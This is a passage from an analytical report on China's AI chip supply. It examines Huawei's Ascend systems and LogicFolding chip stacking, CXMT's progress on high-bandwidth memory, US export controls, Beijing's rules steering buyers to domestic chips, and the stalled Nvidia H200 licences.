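Huawei tries to compensate for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 system links 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 racks, whereas Nvidia's standard system links 72 chips in one rack. Huawei has deployed more than 1,000 of its 910C systems, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026).

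Huawei has announced larger successors than it has shown. In 2025 it announced a system of 8,192 Ascend 950s, but the one on display in July 2026 had 1,024, according to Tom's Hardware. For the Ascend 960, Epoch AI lists a planned system of 15,488 chips. The one Huawei launched in September 2026 holds up to 4,096, up from 1,024 in the previous generation, according to *华为发布新一代AI算力基础设施* (董 and 白, 2026). The system converts electrical signals to light a few centimetres from each processor, because copper cables can't carry so much data far enough.

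In Nvidia's rack, any chip can send data to any other at full speed even while all the others are doing the same. Huawei could match this with 384 chips but cannot with 8,192, so a system of that size does not behave like one large chip. Its design has eight groups of 16 racks, with 64 chips in each rack, and data travelling between groups shares links that may be congested. Huawei advertises how fast each chip can put data into the network, but Epoch AI notes that it does not publish how much the network can carry from one half of the system to the other, which would be a better guide to performance in large training runs.

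Mixture-of-experts models suit this design well. They consist of many specialised parts, only a few of which work on any given piece of text. When the parts are spread over many chips, each chip stores and runs fewer of them, and most messages between chips are tiny.

Better use of existing chips could help as much as a new generation of chips. Huawei claims that its networking lets a 100,000-chip cluster use 35% of its peak computing power, up from 20% (李, 2026, *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场！韬定律立功性能翻倍，剑指英伟达*). If that holds in customers' data centres, they would get 75% more computing power from the same chips. Charlie Chan, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, agrees that system design is narrowing the effective gap. Epoch AI also considers system design Huawei's strongest area, but finds too little evidence from real workloads to conclude that it makes up for the company's weaker chips.

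So far there is better evidence that Huawei's Ascend chips can run AI models than that they can train them. *DeepSeek teams up with Huawei*, an opinion piece in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, says DeepSeek has released the software it uses to serve models on Ascend chips. It claims world-class speed and cost but gives no figures. As of September, DeepSeek and other leading Chinese laboratories still trained their models largely on Nvidia chips.

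### LogicFolding

In May 2026 Huawei announced LogicFolding, a method of stacking two layers of circuits and connecting them by hybrid bonding, which joins tiny copper pads directly. Signals can take a short vertical path instead of a long one across the chip, which saves time and power. Huawei aims to match the density of a 1.4 nm process by 2031 without EUV machines.

The first such chip, the Kirin 9050 Pro, went on sale in a folding phone in September. Huawei reported in a paper that the chip has 238 million transistors per square millimetre, up from 155 million in the previous chip, and that its main processor cores use 41% less power at equal performance. A later report from the website Huawei Central, cited in *Первый чип Huawei с технологией LogicFolding* (2026), puts the increase in density at 28%, compared with about 54% in the paper.

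The analysis firm Kurnal Insights found from independent photographs that Huawei had stacked two dies of about 121 square millimetres each, one for computing and one for cache, the small, fast memory inside a processor. An online analyst cited in IT之家's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟 9050 Pro 裸片显微照首曝* read the photographs as showing that the computing die uses SMIC's N+3 process and the cache die uses the older N+2. A teardown described in Downing's *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says* (2026) likewise showed that the lower die was mostly cache and input-output circuits. Putting cache under a processor is useful, but it is easier than splitting the computing circuits between two layers.

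Huawei's density figure counts the transistors in both layers but the area of only one. Including the area of both layers halves the figure from 238 million to 119 million, which is lower than the previous chip's 155 million. LogicFolding makes a chip faster and more efficient, but it does not get more transistors out of a wafer, so it will not relieve the constraint if wafers become the limit on Ascend production.

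Yield is the other difficulty. Epoch AI supposes that 70% of a small phone chip's dies work. The same density of defects would leave only 12% of 8-square-centimetre dies working. If a factory bonds whole wafers together before it knows which dies are good, both dies in a stack must happen to work:

phone chip: 0.70² ≈ 49%

large accelerator: 0.12² ≈ 1.4%

A factory can avoid much of this loss by testing the dies first and bonding only the good ones, but this takes different equipment. US controls cover neither kind of bonding machine, according to Epoch AI, though they cover some of the tools that make the vertical connections. Heat is also a problem, because an accelerator uses hundreds of watts, compared with perhaps ten for a phone chip.

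The broker Bernstein calls the Kirin an underestimated breakthrough and thinks it has narrowed the gap with Apple's phone chips from about four years to three. Bernstein also warns that yield and heat remain obstacles to mass production. Downing describes a Bloomberg report that Qualcomm, an American designer of phone chips, will license the patents behind LogicFolding. That suggests the patents have commercial value outside China.

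AI chips are years away from benefiting from stacking. TrendForce's *Huawei Expands Tau Scaling Law V2 Paper, Highlighting LogicFolding Path* reports that Huawei's July paper schedules the company's first stacked accelerator, the Ascend 990, for around 2030. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship stacked chips made on a 1.6 nm-class process in 2028.

### Other designers and the self-sufficiency ratio

Huawei is the largest of several Chinese suppliers. The research firm IDC gives Nvidia 34% of the Chinese market and Huawei 28%, followed by Alibaba, Cambricon, Baidu and Hygon, according to Lupa.cz's *Opačný efekt sankcí, Čína vytvořila vlastní AI čipy a podíl Nvidie klesá*. Moore Threads, one of the two designers that BIS put on the Entity List in October 2023, plans a cluster of 100,000 processors with JD Cloud, according to Global Times' *Huawei unveils Ascend 960 SuperPoD as AI computing demand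 grows*. The other Chinese suppliers add competition, but they add less to China's total output than their number suggests because they need the same scarce memory and the same few advanced production lines as Huawei.

Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, claims that Ascend chips already outsell Nvidia's in China, according to Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc*. He gave no figures, and IDC's market share data contradict his claim unless the two cover different periods or one measures units sold and the other revenue.

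Morgan Stanley estimates that China's self-sufficiency ratio for AI chips rose from 20% in 2023 to over 40% in 2026. Ratios of this kind compare sales by Chinese suppliers with all purchases in China, and they can rise without any increase in domestic production. Suppose Chinese customers spend 20 billion yuan on domestic chips and 80 billion on foreign ones, a ratio of 20%. If export controls cut the foreign purchases to 30 billion and nothing else changes, the ratio doubles:

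20 ÷ (20 + 30) = 40%

China would be twice as self-sufficient by this measure but have far fewer chips. Domestic output has in fact grown a lot since 2023, so the ratio reflects both changes. If the ratio measures spending, Huawei's 60% price rise also increases it. It may count an Ascend chip with Taiwanese dies and South Korean memory as fully Chinese, and it would normally leave out Nvidia chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

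Morgan Stanley thinks the Chinese market could reach 646 billion yuan by 2030. Chinese suppliers would need sales of about 258 billion yuan that year to hold a 40% share.

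## High-bandwidth memory

CXMT sells plenty of ordinary computer memory (DRAM), but as of late 2026 neither CXMT nor any other Chinese company could stack it into HBM in volume, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026).

### From wafer to stack

A memory factory begins by printing DRAM chips on a wafer. They are larger than ordinary DRAM chips, partly because they need room for vertical connections. To make these connections, called through-silicon vias, etching tools drill thousands of narrow holes into the silicon and other tools fill them with copper. The factory then glues the wafer to a carrier so that it doesn't crack, and grinds it down to about 50 micrometres, thinner than a typical human hair. Finally, it cuts the wafer into chips, stacks 8 or 12 of them on a base chip and joins the layers, usually with tiny solder bumps.

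A fault in one layer can ruin the whole stack. If each layer has a 98% chance of being attached correctly, 85% of 8-layer stacks work but only 78% of 12-layer stacks do (0.98^8 and 0.98^12). Taller stacks are also harder to cool.

The speed comes from the number of connections:

bandwidth = connections × bits per second on each ÷ 8

A stack of HBM3E, the generation in most of today's accelerators, has 1,024 data connections that each carry up to 9.6 billion bits a second, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*. Together, the connections carry up to about 1.23 trillion bytes a second.

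Accelerators need this speed most when they generate text, because they must read the model's weights again for every new word or part of a word. An H100 can read 3,350 gigabytes a second, so it can read 70 gigabytes of weights at most 48 times a second, however fast its arithmetic is. Operators serve many users with each reading of the weights, but every conversation adds its own data to read.

Memory bandwidth has also grown more slowly than arithmetic speed. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the 16-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips has doubled every 1.43 years, while their memory bandwidth has doubled only about every 3.3 or 3.4 years. At those rates, speed grows about 127-fold in ten years and bandwidth about 8-fold.

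SK Hynix had 50% of worldwide HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and Micron 18% (the total exceeds 100% because of rounding), according to Counterpoint Research figures in Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*. These three companies also lead the market for ordinary DRAM, and they do the stacking themselves, so they can trace a bad stack to the step that spoiled it. A newcomer also has to persuade chip designers to put its memory next to very expensive processors. Even Samsung struggled to do this, failing to win orders for Western accelerators and selling to Chinese customers instead, as Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) recount in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*.

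### The December 2024 control and the stockpile

BIS announced its control on separately sold HBM on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. The rule covers stacks that carry more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. A typical HBM2E stack, two generations older than HBM3E, carries about 410 gigabytes a second and measures about 110 square millimetres. That is about 3.7 gigabytes a second per square millimetre, so the rule covers HBM2E, although Patel and colleagues write that it covers only more advanced memory. Chinese buyers apparently also thought HBM2E was covered, because Epoch AI describes the Samsung memory they rushed to buy as largely HBM2E.

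In the ChinaTalk interview *Dylan Breaks Huawei and Tariffs Right*, Dylan Patel complained that Washington had signalled its ban on high-bandwidth memory exports to China for nine months instead of imposing it at once. By his firm's count, China obtained 13 million stacks, 11.4 million of them directly from Samsung. Samsung delivered 7 million in the month between the announcement and the deadline.

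A 910C uses eight of these 16-gigabyte stacks, so 13 million would be enough for 1.6 million 910Cs if packaging ruined none of them. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei received 80% of the stockpile and that 80% of chips survive packaging. Its production estimates for late 2024 and 2025 then show how much was left:

Huawei's share: 13 million × 0.8 = 10.4 million stacks

300,000 910Bs with four stacks each: 300,000 × 4 ÷ 0.8 = 1.5 million

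610,000 910Cs with eight stacks each: 610,000 × 8 ÷ 0.8 = 6.1 million

That leaves 2.8 million stacks, enough for another 280,000 910Cs. Epoch AI expects Huawei to have used them up by the end of 2026.

Some HBM kept reaching China after the ban. Patel and colleagues accuse two distributors, CoAsia Electronics and Faraday, of supplying non-functional chips with HBM attached, which would exploit the exemption for memory already packaged with a processor. They believe this trade stopped in 2025 after they exposed it. Epoch AI estimates the flow from unusual jumps in the distributors' revenue and calls the result highly speculative. It assumes that smuggled memory let Huawei avoid using about 150,000 chips' worth of its HBM stockpile in 2025.

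### CXMT's rise in ordinary memory

CXMT, which Hefei's state investment company backed early on, was still losing money in 2025. Patel and colleagues say the Big Fund's Phase III put in about $2 billion, but the stake that TrendForce reports belongs to Phase II.

As recently as mid-2025, CXMT was struggling with DDR5, the current standard for computer memory. Its DDR5 chips were 40% larger than Samsung's, and early samples became unstable at around 60°C. After a redesign, only slightly over half of the chips worked, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's CXMT reportedly delays mass production of DDR5 chips to late 2025* (2025).

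In September 2026, CXMT announced mass production on a new manufacturing platform, with features 11.95 nm apart in the part of the chip that stores data. It prints them by quadruple patterning, without EUV. A CXMT vice-president claimed that the process was now "on par with the most advanced mass-produced nodes" (The Business Times, *China’s CXMT says new memory chip platform enters mass production*, 2026). The analysis firm TechInsights measured a spacing of 14.8 nm on the previous platform but has not yet examined the new one.

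CXMT runs three factories that can each process about 100,000 wafers a month, and its planned factories could take the total past 600,000. TrendForce put CXMT's share of worldwide DRAM revenue at 9.5% in the second quarter of 2026. Counterpoint's figure for the same quarter is 10% according to Reuters, but 7% according to Asianet Newsable's *China's CXMT starts HBM3E production amid US semiconductor curbs*.

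CXMT plans to spend the money from its July 2026 stock-market listing on technology upgrades, research and expansion. Its prospectus lists no HBM project, perhaps because one would have attracted Washington's attention.

### CXMT's progress in HBM

Early reports of CXMT's success in HBM were wrong or at least premature. In 2024 Tom's Hardware's *China's CXMT begins mass-producing HBM2 memory well ahead of schedule* relayed a claim that the company had reached mass production two years early, though its yields were unknown. In 2026 the House Select Committee on the CCP still found that China had virtually no domestic supply of HBM. CXMT now sells modern DRAM in large quantities but still struggles with HBM, which suggests that the 2024 article was also wrong to judge assembling a stack easier than making a modern DRAM chip.

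CXMT next sent Huawei samples of HBM3, the generation before HBM3E, and aimed to mass-produce it in 2026. In October 2026, The Information reported that the company had begun making HBM3E in small quantities (*China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*). Cambricon and Alibaba's chip division are testing CXMT's HBM3E and could use it in products in 2027.

Two people familiar with the plans told Reuters that only 20% to 30% of CXMT's HBM3E was usable, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, and that in testing it performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3. One of them expected limited production to begin by the end of December.

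Estimates of how far CXMT lags in high-bandwidth memory range from about two to five years, depending on the measure. SK Hynix and Samsung began commercial production of HBM3E in 2024, about two years before CXMT's first small runs. People familiar with CXMT put the gap at three to five years, which is probably closer to the time it needs to match the Korean companies' yields and volumes. Both Korean companies have moved on to HBM4 and have sent customers samples of HBM4E, while CXMT has not publicly confirmed its HBM3E.

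The tools for stacking are easier for China to get than EUV machines. Epoch AI lists few restrictions on the machines that grind wafers and none on those that glue them to carriers. Lam Research needs a licence to sell China its tools for etching the vias, but Tokyo Electron does not. The best bonding machines for HBM3 are restricted, though Patel and colleagues think CXMT can get by with older, slower ones. CXMT also bought years' worth of tools in 2024 because it expected to be added to the Entity List, but as of September 2025 it had not been.

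### Packaging firms, YMTC and Huawei

CXMT has relied partly on outside companies for stacking. It made HBM samples with Tongfu, a packaging firm whose filings mention only DRAM and flash memory. JCET, the packaging company that grew with the Big Fund's help, is also developing the vias and stacking. CXMT is now building its own HBM packaging plant in Shanghai for at least 17.1 billion yuan. The plant is due by the end of 2026, with capacity for about 30,000 units a month.

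YMTC does not appear to make HBM, but it has useful experience with hybrid bonding, which it already uses in its flash memory. Samsung licensed YMTC's bonding patents in 2025. YMTC is also testing ordinary DRAM at about 5,000 wafers a month and plans to use roughly half of its third factory for DRAM. In early 2024, XMC, a foundry that YMTC controlled until July 2026, began building an HBM line with a capacity of 3,000 wafers a month. Tom's Hardware found no confirmed production there, although Epoch AI assumes that XMC makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT.

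Huawei designs its own memory for the Ascend 950 but doesn't say who makes it. The 950DT has four stacks and an advertised bandwidth of 4 terabytes per second (TB/s), so each stack must supply 1 TB/s. A standard HBM3 stack supplies about 0.82 TB/s. If CXMT's stacks perform like HBM3, a 950DT that uses them could fall short of its advertised bandwidth.

### How many accelerators the memory allows

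For a given supply of memory, the most accelerators that Huawei can finish is

accelerators = stacks × packaging yield ÷ stacks per accelerator

In 2025 Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make about 2 million stacks in 2026. If Huawei gets 75% of them and packaging ruins one chip in five, as Epoch AI assumes, they are enough for

2,000,000 × 0.75 × 0.8 ÷ 4 = 300,000 Ascend 950DTs

Epoch AI's own model gives 240,000, but it uses wafer estimates from SemiAnalysis, Patel's firm, so the two results are not independent. Patel and colleagues calculated that China's advanced logic factories could support more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if they made nothing else, so a tenth of that capacity would be enough for 500,000. Without foreign memory, HBM would clearly have been the limit on production in 2026.

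The limit is less clear for 2027. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to start 30,000 HBM wafers a month by the end of 2026 and 55,000 a year later. A wafer takes about five months to become a finished accelerator, so the accelerators of 2027 come from wafers started between August 2026 and July 2027, about 385,000 in all if growth is steady. If each memory chip measures 1.1 square centimetres (an assumption), a wafer has room for enough chips for about 80 eight-layer stacks:

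385,000 × 80 × 25% yield ≈ 7.7 million stacks

Epoch AI assumes Huawei's share will fall to 70% in 2027, which gives Huawei 5.4 million stacks. If the yield matched SK Hynix's 70%, Huawei would get 15 million. Huawei's next chip, the 960DT, would need about eight stacks of the fastest HBM3E to reach its planned memory bandwidth of 9.6 trillion bytes a second. The table leaves out packaging losses, which affect both memory and logic.

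| Chip | Memory for, at 25% yield | Memory for, at 70% yield |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950DT, four stacks | 1.3 million | 3.8 million |
| Ascend 960DT, eight stacks | 0.7 million | 1.9 million |

Goujon and colleagues estimate that China can make enough logic dies for between 1.2 million and more than 6 million Ascends in 2027. If logic output is near the top of that range, memory limits Ascend production in every case. At the bottom, logic is the limit in every case except the 960DT at today's yield. But the low estimate assumes that only a quarter of China's 7 nm capacity goes to Ascends, and China could raise that share if it had memory to spare.

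### The dispute over the binding limit

Beijing's behaviour suggests that memory is the tighter constraint. According to Patel and colleagues, it asked Washington to relax controls on HBM in the 2025 trade talks but did not ask for lithography tools or more access to TSMC. CXMT's decision to start production while discarding most of its output also suggests that its customers are desperate. Reuters reports that HBM costs several times more through unofficial channels, and that Huawei and three other Chinese designers have raised their prices by 20% to 50% as memory costs made it harder to increase production.

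The House Select Committee on the CCP sees shortages of both high-bandwidth memory and logic chips, and writes that SMIC has yet to make advanced logic chips in production volume. This is hard to reconcile with the 7 nm phone chips that Huawei has sold for years. The claim is more plausible for large AI dies, whose yields nobody outside the companies knows.

Patel and colleagues predicted in 2025 that Huawei could not make a million Ascend chips in 2026 without more foreign HBM. Epoch AI later estimated 1.5 million, but half of these are 950PRs, which it thinks use slower memory similar to that in phones. Patel and colleagues had dismissed such memory as unsuitable for leading models. Huawei appears to have worked around part of the shortage by designing the 950PR for prefill, the stage of inference that needs the least memory bandwidth.

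That conclusion depends on what memory the 950PR uses. Tom's Hardware writes that a card with this chip carries 112 gigabytes of HBM. Epoch AI infers that the chip does not use HBM, because its bandwidth is low and a purported photograph shows the memory too far from the processor to be HBM. If Tom's Hardware is right, 750,000 of these chips would need 84 million gigabytes of HBM. Even at 24 gigabytes each, CXMT's 2 million stacks would hold only 48 million, so Huawei would have a large unidentified supplier. Epoch AI's explanation seems more likely.

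### The worldwide shortage and CXMT's incentives

American AI companies have contributed to CXMT's success in conventional DRAM. Their orders led SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron to move capacity to HBM, which reduced the supply of conventional DRAM and raised its price. In the first nine months of 2026, CXMT's revenue was 269 billion yuan, more than eight times as much as a year earlier. It made a net profit of 132 billion yuan, compared with a loss of 5.3 billion a year earlier. That profit is more than twice the 57.9 billion yuan it raised on the stock market.

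CXMT can therefore pay for HBM lines without much new state money, but it has less commercial reason to use them. Its gross margin was about 85% in the first half of 2026, and every wafer it uses for HBM is one it cannot use for ordinary memory. If both kinds of wafer held the same amount of memory, but 80% of the ordinary memory worked and only 25% of the HBM did, CXMT would have to charge 3.2 times as much per gigabyte of HBM to earn the same revenue per wafer, not counting the cost of stacking.

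Chinese accelerator designers may be willing to pay that price, given the prices on the unofficial market. CXMT's state shareholders may also want it to make HBM even if DDR5 is more profitable. If the shortage ends and DRAM prices fall, CXMT will give up less by switching wafers to HBM, but it will also have less profit to spend on the equipment.

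## Chinese rules that steer buyers to domestic chips

CXMT's ordinary memory sells easily because it is a standard product and the world is short of it. AI accelerators are harder to sell because a customer who switches from Nvidia to Huawei must rewrite software and find the faults in a young product, while most of the benefit goes to later customers. As a hypothetical example, the first large customer might lose 3 billion yuan in delays while Huawei fixes its programming tools, and the improved tools might then be worth 1 billion yuan to each of ten companies. Together the ten would gain 10 billion yuan for 3 billion, but none wants to go first and lose 3 billion to gain 1 billion. Grants for research and factories don't change that incentive. A government can change it by paying the first customers to switch or by forcing them to, and Beijing does both.

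This approach has worked for simpler chips. The Brazilian news site iG reports that 95% of China's smart electricity meters use Chinese microchips. But a meter chip does one simple task for years, and changing its supplier doesn't require retraining a large AI model.

### Data centres and chip factories

In November 2025, sources told Reuters that new data centre projects with any state funding could use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel orders for them, according to Free Malaysia Today's *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025). Regulators would decide on more advanced projects case by case. Most Chinese data centres have received some state money, so the guidance could affect most of the market. The sources did not know whether it applied nationally or only in certain provinces. Thubron's *China bans Nvidia,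 AMD, and Intel AI chips from state-funded data centers* notes that at least one project in the north-west that had planned to use Nvidia chips was put on hold before construction began.

A draft plan from 2026 would go further and guarantee orders. The Decoder's *Beijing's $295 billion AI buildout would require 80 percent domestic chips* relays a Bloomberg report that China intends to spend about 2 trillion yuan over five years on a national network of data centres, mostly run by state-owned telecoms companies. At least 80% of the technology would come from Chinese suppliers. If half the money went on chips and other computing equipment (an assumption), those suppliers would sell the network about 160 billion yuan worth a year:

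2,000 billion × 0.5 × 0.8 ÷ 5 = 160 billion yuan

These sales would exceed the capital of the Big Fund's third phase in little more than two years. Most of the revenue would cover the cost of making the equipment, so it isn't comparable to an investment of that size. But the sales would give Huawei and its rivals a reason to expand that no shareholder can provide. The plan is at an early stage and its details may change, according to The Insider's *Китай потратит $295 млрд на сеть дата-центров, чтобы вытеснить Nvidia*.

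A data centre that replaces its foreign accelerators still contains other foreign equipment. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that the agency in charge of state-owned companies had surveyed those companies' data centres on their use of switches from Broadcom, an American company. Switches pass data between servers, and Broadcom's could account for as much as 90% of those in use. According to The Standard's *China surveys Broadcom switch use in state data centers, FT reports* (2026), the agency may informally advise the data centres to use fewer Broadcom switches.

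Chip factories also face a quota, under a rule Beijing has not published. Reuters reported in December 2025 that chipmakers seeking approval for new capacity must show that at least half of their equipment will be Chinese. Officials usually reject applications that fall short, but they relax the requirement for advanced production lines, where Chinese tools are not fully available.

Half is a demanding target if it refers to spending. A factory that spends a quarter of its equipment budget on foreign lithography machines would need to buy two thirds of everything else from Chinese suppliers (50 ÷ 75), well above their current market share. The quota probably helps Chinese toolmakers most on older kinds of chips, where it gives them long production runs in which to find faults. Because advanced lines are exempt, AI chip factories face the least pressure to switch to Chinese tools.

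### Cheaper electricity

Local governments also pay some of the extra cost of using Chinese chips. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia, provinces with many data centres, had increased subsidies that cut some large data centres' electricity bills by up to half. Data centres with foreign chips did not qualify. The subsidies followed complaints from ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent about the cost of running domestic chips, which needed 30% to 50% more electricity than Nvidia's H20 for the same output.

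A 50% electricity discount more than offsets the higher power use of domestic chips. A domestic chip that uses 40% more electricity at half the price has a power bill 30% lower than the foreign chip's (1.4 × 0.5 = 0.7). But electricity is a small part of the cost of AI computing. An H100-class chip, with its share of the server and cooling, draws about 1.3 kilowatts, or about 11,400 kilowatt-hours a year. A discount of 0.4 yuan per kilowatt-hour would save less than $700 a year on hardware that costs tens of thousands of dollars. The discount removes the objection that domestic chips cost more to power, but it would hardly persuade a company to risk a failed training run.

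### The H20, from ban to boycott

Beijing's treatment of the H20 was the first sign that it would turn down American chips Washington was willing to sell. The Trump administration halted H20 exports in April 2025 and reversed its decision three months later (Becher 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). News emerged in August that Washington would take 15% of the revenue from such sales in return for export licences.

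Chinese officials then began urging companies to avoid the H20. The industry ministry asked large firms, including Alibaba and ByteDance, to explain why they had chosen it over Chinese products. State media called the chip unsafe, outdated and bad for the environment. Because none of this was a formal ban, officials can tighten or relax the guidance during trade talks, and they can exempt a company that badly needs chips without having to publish the exception.

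The pressure on buyers seems to have worked. Nvidia reported $4.6 billion in H20 sales for the quarter that ended in April 2025, all made before the export ban. In the quarter that ended in October, when exports were allowed again, it sold about $50 million. Some buyers had probably stocked up before the ban, but that can hardly explain a fall of almost 99%.

### The H200 licences

In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has more than six times the H20's TPP. Under the January 2026 rule, BIS reviews licence applications case by case instead of presuming it will refuse them. The rule capped sales to China at half of those in the United States and required that exports not reduce the supply available to American customers, that buyers screen their own customers, and that an independent laboratory in the United States test the chips. Financial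 Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists these conditions along with a 25% tariff. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but Washington can collect its share as an import tariff because the chips pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan.

Companies asked to sell China 3.4 million chips, and BIS approved more than 879,000, about a quarter, according to licensing records released in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026). The figures cover Nvidia's H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X from December 2025 to May 2026. BIS approved 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). All four are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. Jeffrey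 Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed his staff to work faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

None of the approved chips had arrived by May. On 14 July, Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that there had been "very few shipments" and called the quantity "trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

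That month The Information reported that Chinese officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could buy limited numbers of H200s to train models. Total approvals might be fewer than 200,000 chips, and Beijing wanted companies to prioritize Chinese processors for inference (running a trained model). By late August ByteDance and Tencent had received their first deliveries, but James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland.

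In November Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland while Beijing withheld approval for large imports. Several big internet companies had each obtained about 10,000, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. The 600,000 figure comes from two anonymous sources and is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. In the quarter to 25 October, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation, or about 89,000 chips at iG's price of about $27,000 each. At that price, 600,000 chips would have cost $16 billion. Nvidia may not have counted most of the Hong Kong chips as sold, or the sources may have overstated their number.

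On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping these chips to China. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Three days later Treasury Secretary Bessent said, "I wouldn't anticipate any change in the policy", according to International Business Times' *Bessent Says Jensen Huang Never Came Up in Trump's China Talks*. In early December, American policy still allowed H200 sales to China, but Nvidia had stopped selling the chips there and Beijing had mostly not let them in. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) treats withdrawal of the licences as one possibility.

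### What the restrictions cost AI developers

Official pressure contributed to DeepSeek's failed attempt to train its R2 model on Huawei chips. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that authorities had encouraged the company to use Huawei's Ascend chips after the success of its earlier R1 model. Technical problems in training were the main reason R2 missed its planned May launch. DeepSeek returned to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for inference, the same split that Beijing was recommending to everyone a year later.

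Inference is easier than training to move to domestic chips because hardware failures disrupt less work. If a server fails during inference, the operator can send its questions to another. In a large training run, thousands of chips work on the same calculation for weeks, and one failure can stop them all. Engineers save the model's state at intervals and restart from the last copy, but they lose any work done since. Suppose each chip fails on average once in five years, or about 44,000 hours. A cluster of 10,000 chips would have a failure every four or five hours. If the chips failed three times as often, it would have one every hour and a half.

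In January 2026 Zhipu, a Beijing AI company, announced an image model that it had trained entirely on Ascend chips. This shows that training on domestic chips is possible, but the model was far smaller than a leading language model, so it is weak evidence that the chips can handle the kind of run DeepSeek failed to complete.

Even a company that succeeds with both kinds of chip has to maintain two versions of its software. Its engineers write and test code to make a model run fast on Nvidia's chips, then repeat much of that work for Huawei's. This is hardest for smaller laboratories, though they may also be less exposed to official guidance than Alibaba or ByteDance.

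Companies that insist on Nvidia chips pay heavily for them. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier. At the October price, 10,000 chips with their servers would cost over $1.1 billion, about $750 million more than a year earlier. Part of the increase may come from the worldwide memory shortage.

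The shortage has also made buyers less choosy. In 2025 Chinese companies showed little interest in the RTX 6000D, a slowed-down Nvidia card they considered expensive for its performance, and hoped Washington would allow something better. In October 2026 Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of a similar card, the RTX PRO 5500, at about $11,400 each. Total Chinese orders exceeded 6 million. Nvidia expected to make at most 3 million for customers worldwide in 2027, and one source said customers might get only 5% to 10% of their orders, according to The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*. Buyers who expect rationing tend to order more than they need, so true demand is probably well below 6 million.

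### How much computing power Beijing gives up

Karson Elmgren of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, told iG that Beijing's reluctance suggests it does not consider the short-term advantages of American chips decisive and trusts that China can replace them in the medium term. If so, Beijing is knowingly accepting a shortage to protect its suppliers. Bessent also said that China orders few H200s because it is trying to build its own chip industry, but he thinks that industry is probably still many years behind (World Journal's *貝森特：Nvidia晶片Ｈ200賣中國的政策不變*).

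The alternative explanation is that Beijing blocks foreign chips only where Chinese ones are good enough. The preference for domestic chips in inference and the exception for advanced production lines both fit this, as does the data centre plan's 80% quota, which leaves room for some foreign equipment. Keeping most of the licensed H200s outside the mainland fits too, since Chinese companies can still use chips in Singapore or Malaysia while Huawei faces less competition at home.

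But being good enough for a task is different from being available in sufficient numbers. The big internet companies want the RTX PRO 5500 mainly for inference, which is where Beijing considers domestic chips adequate. And the price of H200 servers tripled on the mainland while a large stock reportedly sat across the border in Hong Kong. If the count of 600,000 is right, those chips would add considerably to Chinese supply. With Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's output and the TPP figures for each chip:

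H200s in Hong Kong: 600,000 × 15,800 ≈ 9.5 billion TPP

Huawei's output in 2026: 1,070,000 × 8,000 + 430,000 × 12,500 ≈ 13.9 billion TPP

Beijing would be holding back the equivalent of two thirds of Huawei's production for the year. Even if the Hong Kong stock is much smaller, the 879,000 approved chips would have matched Huawei's entire output. Beijing did not cause all of that shortfall, since Nvidia had to make the chips and meet the American conditions. But CSET researcher Jacob Feldgoise said China had largely refused deliveries even before Nvidia stopped them, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026).

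The evidence therefore suggests that Beijing is making a real sacrifice, which it limits by admitting some chips for training. The choice is also more reasonable than it looks from server prices alone. Washington stopped H20 sales with little warning in 2025, and Nvidia ended H200 shipments in 2026 without explanation. A Chinese company that had planned its next model around either chip would have lost its supply.

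Chinese companies could offset part of the loss by renting Nvidia chips abroad, but the November 2026 rule on remote access makes that much harder. If Beijing now lets the Hong Kong chips in, its earlier refusal probably depended on access to computing power elsewhere. If it still keeps them out, it is willing to give up more computing power for self-reliance than it has so far.

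## Which dependencies have narrowed, and whether the controls sped this up

China has almost caught up in ordinary computer memory and has narrowed the gap considerably in etching and deposition tools, but it still buys nearly all its finer lithography machines abroad. The table lists seven cases, roughly from the narrowest gap to the widest, though the order is partly a matter of judgement because the gaps are measured in different units.

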